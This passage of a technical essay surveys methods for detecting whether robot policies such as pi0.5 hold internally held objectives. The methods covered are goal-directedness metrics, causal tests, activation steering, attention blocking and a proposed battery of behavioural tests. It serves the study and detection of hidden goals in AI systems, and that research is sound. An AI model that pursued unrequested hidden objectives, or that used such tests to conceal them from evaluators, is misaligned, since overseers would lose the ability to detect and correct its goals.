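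$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\ln \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \ln \tfrac{1}{n}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(d \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d,\, s]}$$

where $d$ is the choice, $s$ what the system observes and $n$ the number of options. The number $\beta$ stands for competence. At zero the imaginary system chooses at random, and at high values it almost always takes the best option. The formula uses whichever $\beta$ predicts best, so a clumsy system can still get a positive score. In the paper's example, a mouse that can go left or right heads for the cheese 80% of the time and scores 0.19. A mouse that never errs scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

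Now put ketchup and milk on a table and ask a robot for each of them half the time. Say it fetches the requested item in 90% of trials. For the goal "ketchup in the basket", the imaginary system has to give ketchup the same probability under both instructions, because this goal does not depend on them. The robot fetched ketchup in half of all trials, so the best prediction is 50% and the score is 0. For the goal "the requested item in the basket", the best prediction is 90%, and the score is

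$$0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 - \ln 0.5 = 0.37$$

A robot that fetches ketchup 90% of the time, whatever the instruction, gets the reverse of these scores. The last row of the table uses figures close to π0.5's results when the instructions were swapped.

| Robot | Fetches ketchup when asked for ketchup | Fetches ketchup when asked for milk | MEG for "ketchup in the basket" | MEG for "requested item in the basket" |
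|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions | 90% | 10% | 0 | 0.37 |
| Prefers ketchup | 90% | 90% | 0.37 | 0 |
| Similar to π0.5 | 98% | 87% | 0.43 | 0.01 |

MacDermott and colleagues note that when a system takes an instruction as input, the utility function must be able to refer to that instruction. Otherwise, an obedient robot would look aimless. They also note that a robot that reliably fetched the wrong item would score as high as an obedient one, unless the score is made negative for doing worse than chance.

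The score of 0.43 for ketchup doesn't show that the policy holds an objective internally, because a habit would produce the same score. Testing across a wider range of scenes helps distinguish the two. For example, six LIBERO scenes have tomato sauce among their six items, but the sauce is the usual item to fetch in only one of them. A policy that always goes for the usual item gets the maximum score for "tomato sauce in the basket" in that scene. Across all six scenes, it fetches the sauce one time in six, as often as a robot that picks items at random, so its score is 0.

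One of the paper's theorems helps in testing for long-term objectives. If the robot's actions can affect next week only through the state of the kitchen tonight, then the robot is at least as goal-directed towards tonight's state as towards next week's. Testers can therefore check tonight whether the robot is preparing for next week, as long as they measure the right thing, such as which batteries are on the charger.

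### Changing what an action leads to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse on ice, with cheese in the square to its right 90% of the time and to its left otherwise. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and slips the opposite way 25% of the time, so a hungry mouse heads right. The experimenters then change the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, and let it learn this over repeated trials. If the mouse starts heading left, it had been heading right because that usually led to the cheese.

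The same method can distinguish ends from means. If the experimenters also make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, and the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, then it cared about its position only because of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which are goals, given enough experiments of this kind and several assumptions, including that the agents choose optimally.

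One could fit the fridge with a mechanism that makes the door spring open when pushed and close when someone pulls a cord. A person who wanted the fridge closed would soon start pulling the cord, but a policy with frozen weights probably wouldn't. By this definition a thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep switching the heater on after someone had turned the heater into a cooler. The thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent, since the designers would have built it differently. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that in reinforcement learning the training process is an agent but the trained policy generally isn't.

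So the agent here would be the robot company's training process, and the network in the kitchen would be one of its products, which fits Butlin's emphasis on training history. But the word "generally" allows exceptions. A policy with memory can change its approach within a single attempt, as MEM did after missing a chopstick, and training on many kinds of door could teach a policy to look for a cord. Failing the test is also little reassurance, because a frozen policy can be very good at producing one outcome as long as the world works as it did in training.

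### Agent or device

A third measure treats agency as a question of which description predicts better. In *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), a device is a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent is a goal plus a procedure that mostly picks the best action for it. If the two are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

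where $M_g$ is the probability that the agent descriptions, averaged together, assign to the observed actions, and $M_d$ is the same for the device descriptions.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. An agent's possible goals were the balloons, while a device could respond only to its last move and whatever was in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of the agent description. When it ran in circles, they were more than a hundred million to one in favour of the device description. The test also classified a triangle that turned at every wall as a device, although one could describe it as wanting to avoid walls.

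In another run, the triangle set off for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. An agent description with a single fixed goal predicted this movement worse than the device description did. Agent descriptions that allowed occasional changes of goal predicted it much better than the device description. A robot that changes course with each new instruction could therefore count as an agent, but the result would not show whether its goals came from inside it.

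The result also depends on whether the device descriptions can refer to the prompt. If they can, "move to whatever the prompt names" is a short rule that predicts an obedient robot's behaviour very well. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence, since they present their probability as relative to an observer's background knowledge. Kenton and colleagues raise a different objection. A single choice between two options, such as the ketchup and the milk, already has such a short description that adding a goal cannot shorten it.

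### Many goals fit the same behaviour

None of these measures can show that a robot has exactly one goal. If a utility function may refer to the robot's own movements, the goal "make precisely these movements" fits any deterministic policy perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest leaving the system's actions out of the utility function or penalising complicated goals. Neither remedy rules out the goal "put this scene's usual item in the basket", because it concerns outcomes and takes few words to state. The policy from the six tomato-sauce scenes gets the maximum score for this goal.

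Sensible goals overlap too. MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal policies in a small grid where the goal could cover more or fewer squares. As the goal covered more squares, the policies' scores for the true goal fell, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing the goal. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the policies always went to the nearest goal squares, as if those were the whole goal. By the same logic, a robot that learned to put shirts anywhere on a table but always used the closest corner would seem to have that corner as its goal.

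Testers can make the opposite mistake by leaving something out. A robot pursuing an outcome that nobody measures gets a misleadingly low MEG. In the causal method, if the experimenters leave the cheese out of their model, the mouse's position appears to be its goal.

This objection is correct, but it does not make the choice of goal arbitrary. Each new situation eliminates some candidates, as the other five scenes eliminated tomato sauce. The candidates that survive many varied tests may still differ, but they mostly imply the same next actions for the robot. The remaining differences matter in situations unlike any of the tests, which include many that worry safety researchers.

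### Agency in how a system processes information

Some researchers think that starting from behaviour is the mistake. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, argue that systems can behave alike while working very differently inside, so a test of outward performance risks confusing mimicry with agency. They sort systems by how their processing depends on the past:

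- Class I systems react to the current input and have no memory, like a simple thermostat.
- Class II systems have an internal state, so earlier inputs matter, but the rule for combining inputs with the state never changes.
- Class III systems change the rule itself as a result of their own activity.

They write the simplest Class III system as

$$R_t = \mathcal{T}_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mathcal{T}_{t+1} = \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t, R_t)$$

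where $I_t$ is the input, $R_t$ the response, $\varepsilon_t$ random noise, $\mathcal{T}_t$ the current rule and $\mathcal{G}$ the way the rule changes after each response. Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though being one is not enough. Their simulated example is an electrical component that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity, and presumably nobody thinks it has goals.

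A policy like π0.5, with frozen weights and no memory, applies the same $\mathcal{T}$ to every camera image, so by this standard it cannot be an agent, however skilful it is. Policies with memory are harder to classify. Kagan and colleagues put recurrent neural networks in Class III, although the weights of such a network can also be frozen, with only its internal state changing. Kagan and colleagues' self-adjusting component also follows a fixed law if its sensitivity counts as part of its state. Whether the written summary in MEM makes a robot Class II or Class III seems to depend largely on how one describes it.

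The proposal doesn't help much with internally held objectives. A rule that never changes can include "close any open fridge", and a robot following that rule would need monitoring whether or not it counted as an agent. The proposal may be more useful for its original purpose, which includes comparing machines with living neural tissue.

### Redirecting a network from inside

The last of the four conditions concerns causes inside the network, so testing it requires changing the network's activations while it runs. An early success with this method involved a network that finds cheese in mazes. The researchers who studied goal misgeneralization in CoinRun had trained it with the cheese always near the top right corner, and a different team later examined how it worked. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

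In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) used three distances in the maze to predict whether the network would go for the cheese. They were right in 82.4% of cases, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. Being close to the cheese made the network more likely to go for it. They then looked at 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a small map of the maze, and found 11 that showed where the cheese was.

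To test whether the network used these maps, the researchers replaced the maps' contents with values from other mazes. The network's preferred move at the decisive junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. In a simpler experiment, they raised one activation out of 32,768 to mark cheese at a false location on one map. The agent often walked to that spot and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese was more effective than editing the map, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

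After the edit changed the destination, the network still found its own route there around the walls, as one would expect if the edited activation represented a target. The study could not test whether a goal survives a change of instruction, because the network took no instructions. Its tendency to head for the corner is the better candidate for an internally held objective, since it appeared in many mazes and nothing visible in them prompted it.

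Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) later did something similar with robots in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. They grouped units inside VLAs by meaning and activated them while the robot worked. This changed how the robot moved, such as its speed, which is more like adjusting its style than its goal.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded a policy's activations during one task, then wrote them into the same policy at every step while it faced a different scene with a different instruction. When they overwrote two of the last layers of π0.5's action expert, the policy's movements resembled those of the recorded task rather than the requested one 99.6% of the time over 1,968 simulated episodes. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. Results were similar for two other VLAs, but the figure was only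 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5.

They repeated this on a real arm. With activations recorded during a block-stacking task, the arm went for the blocks in 26 of 26 trials, even though the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. The reverse worked in 18 of 26 trials. When they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and closed its gripper on empty air or on whatever block was there.

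Grant and colleagues conclude that these activations contain a movement tied to fixed coordinates, not an idea such as "pick up the toy". They think this explains why fine-tuned policies often fail when someone shifts an object slightly. Their conclusion seems right about the activations they replaced, but those come so late in the network that the movement is mostly determined by then. Replacing them at every step is almost like playing back a recording of the arm. Without the intervention, the same policy went to the object in its new position, so it must normally use the camera to find its target.

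Unlike the edit to the maze network, which changed the target and left the network to compute the route, this edit replaced the route itself. Nothing in the network corrected that route when the target had moved.

When the instruction was empty, Grant and colleagues could restore the right task in four of the five VLAs by editing activations in the vision-language part at the positions where the instruction's words would be. Random edits and edits for the wrong task did not work. This is good evidence that, while the robot pursues an externally supplied goal, the goal is held in activations that the instruction normally produces and the next instruction replaces.

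### Blocking paths through the network

Another test is to cut connections inside the policy and see what it can no longer do. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this in *VLA-Trace* by blocking attention, the mechanism by which one part of a network's input affects how it processes another. In π0.5, they could block the movement computation's direct access to the instruction, block its access to the images, or prevent the words and images from influencing each other beforehand. Each success rate in the table is based on 200 simulated episodes.

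| What the researchers blocked in π0.5 | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.0% | 99.5% | 93.5% |
| Movement reading the words | 96.5% | 98.0% | 39.0% |
| Movement reading the images | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Words and images influencing each other | 11.5% | 71.5% | 0.0% |
| Words and images influencing each other, and movement reading the words | 10.5% | 46.0% | 71.5% |

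The LIBERO-Goal column is the most informative, because the policy cannot identify its task there without the instruction. Stopping the movement computation from reading the words made no difference. Stopping the words and images from influencing each other reduced success to about one in ten, as if the policy could no longer identify its task. So the instruction seems to affect the arm's movements mainly by changing how the network represents the images. The low direct contribution from the words that *Encoded but Not in Control* measured is therefore compatible with the words determining the task.

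OpenVLA, an older VLA, works differently. It failed every task when its movement computation could not read the prompt, but it still kept some of its ability without direct access to the images.

In the LIBERO-10 column, blocking the exchange between words and images reduced success to zero, but also blocking the words from the movement computation brought it back to 71.5%. Evidently the first cut left the network with confusing signals, and the second removed them. A failure after a cut can therefore mean that the network needed the information, or only that the cut put the network into a state it had never been in. Shi and colleagues say that their cuts test what is necessary, and that showing what is sufficient requires putting activations back in. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) does this by patching activations in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 under changed instructions.

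### Why decodable information is not yet a goal

A probe can show that a policy's activations contain certain information, but not that the policy has a goal involving it. For example, a probe could probably estimate the time of day from the activations of a kitchen robot near a window, because the light in its camera images changes, but the robot need not have a goal about the time. Networks that process rich images contain a great deal of information they don't use.

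Grant and colleagues could tell from a policy's late layers which kind of instruction it had received, with over 99% accuracy, even where the instruction hardly affected its behaviour. Similarly, probes found the word "milk" inside policies while the robot was moving towards the ketchup. To count as a goal, the information has to affect behaviour in a particular way. If engineers change the activation that supposedly stands for "fridge closed" so that it stands for "fridge open", the robot should start opening fridges, by whatever means the situation requires. If it only jerks its arm or stops working, the activation affected behaviour but was not a goal.

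Even then, the goal might have come from the prompt. To show that it is internally held, engineers would have to show that the same activation affects behavior under unrelated instructions, and that suppressing it removes the robot's tendency to seek out fridges but not its ability to close one on request. MacDermott and colleagues hope to combine the two approaches by computing MEG for utility functions that take a network's internal activations as input. This would search for goals expressed in the network's own representations, though their experiments so far have been in a small grid.

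### A battery of behavioural tests

Interpretability research on robots is still young, so much of the evidence will have to come from behavioural tests. No single test can distinguish an internally held objective from both an externally supplied goal and a habit, but a set of tests can. Each row of the table applies to some outcome that the policy is suspected of favouring.

| Test | Internally held objective | Externally supplied goal | Habit | Run on robots? | Likeliest false positive |
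|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | Same outcome in many different scenes | Nothing purposeful | Each scene's usual task | Yes, in simulation | A default task that many scenes share |
| Contradictory instructions | Still works towards the outcome | Does as asked | Usual task in familiar scenes | Yes, in simulation and on real arms | The policy doesn't understand the wording |
| Blocked routes | Finds another way, whatever the instruction | Finds another way while the instruction asks for the outcome | Repeats the movement or stalls | Indirectly: people undid finished steps | Demonstrators had dealt with similar obstacles |
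| Favoured object hidden | Looks for it | Looks for it only if asked | Does something else or stalls | Partly: researchers masked or removed objects | Lifting covers is itself a trained habit |
| Side effect shared by unrelated instructions | Recurs, by different means | Absent unless requested | Recurs where demonstrators did it, in the same way | Related test on a language model, o3 | Something all the demonstrators did |
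| Changed orchestrator | Outcome stays | Outcome changes with the instructions | Stays in familiar scenes | Indirectly: a person coached π0.7 | Both orchestrators give similar instructions |

The results for empty instructions mostly suggest habit. In LIBERO-Object, where the scene identifies the task, Grant and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96.0% of trials without an instruction, and π0.5 in 31.6%. SmolVLA failed all 500 trials. In LIBERO-Goal, where the scene leaves the task open, π0.5 succeeded in only 5.8%. A policy with its own objective should have pursued it in both sets of scenes, perhaps most clearly where the scene didn't indicate another task.

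A policy can appear to defy an instruction that it doesn't understand. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials, slightly more often than when they asked for it normally. A policy that was resisting the instruction would behave this way, but so would one whose training had never included the word "not". A better test contradicts the suspected objective in words the policy has been shown to understand. For example, if it reliably follows "open the fridge" in other situations, an engineer can give that instruction just after the robot has closed the door and see whether it complies.

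Shi and colleagues painted the target out of π0.5's camera images, which is close to hiding the favoured object. The policy's success rate fell by an average of 76 percentage points, more than with any other mask they tried. This shows that the policy needs to see its target, but not that it lacks an objective, because a robot with a strong objective and no memory would also fail if the object vanished from every image. Hiding the ketchup under a bowl would be a fairer test, as long as the robot saw it happen, could remember it and had lifted bowls for other reasons.

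The closest results on blocked routes come from experiments such as those in *PRTS*, where people undid steps the robot had finished. The instruction was still in the prompt, so redoing the step is consistent with an externally supplied goal. A more revealing test would block the outcome while the robot had a different task. For example, one could wedge the fridge door open with a bottle, ask the robot to wipe the counter, and see whether it removes the bottle.

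Changing the orchestrator while keeping the policy builds on the substitution argument, which placed the task-level goal in whatever chooses the steps. If the fridge still ends up closed whether the steps come from ER 2, another planner or a person who never mentions it, the planner is not the cause. Replacing the policy while keeping the orchestrator should then make the effect disappear. Both a habit and an objective in the policy would persist when the orchestrator changes, so this test locates the cause in the policy without showing which of the two it is.

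Shared side effects are probably the best place to start, since engineers can look for them without guessing the objective. They could photograph a kitchen before and after 200 unrelated jobs and list the changes that no instruction asked for. Suppose the spare battery ends up on the charger after 40 of the jobs. If demonstrators doing similar jobs put it there 5% of the time, a robot that only imitated them would do so about 10 times, and rarely more than 20 times by chance. The engineers could then move the charger, or block the way to it, and see whether the robot still gets the battery there.

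Some of a thousand possible changes will look significant by chance, so the engineers would have to repeat the test in a second kitchen. They would also need to check how training scored the robot. If a charged battery had helped the robot finish more jobs during reinforcement learning, the training could have strengthened a habit of charging the battery. The engineers could test for such a habit by making the battery worthless to the robot, as in the outcome-devaluation test. They would give the robot a mains cable, let it learn that the battery no longer matters, and count how often it still goes to the charger.
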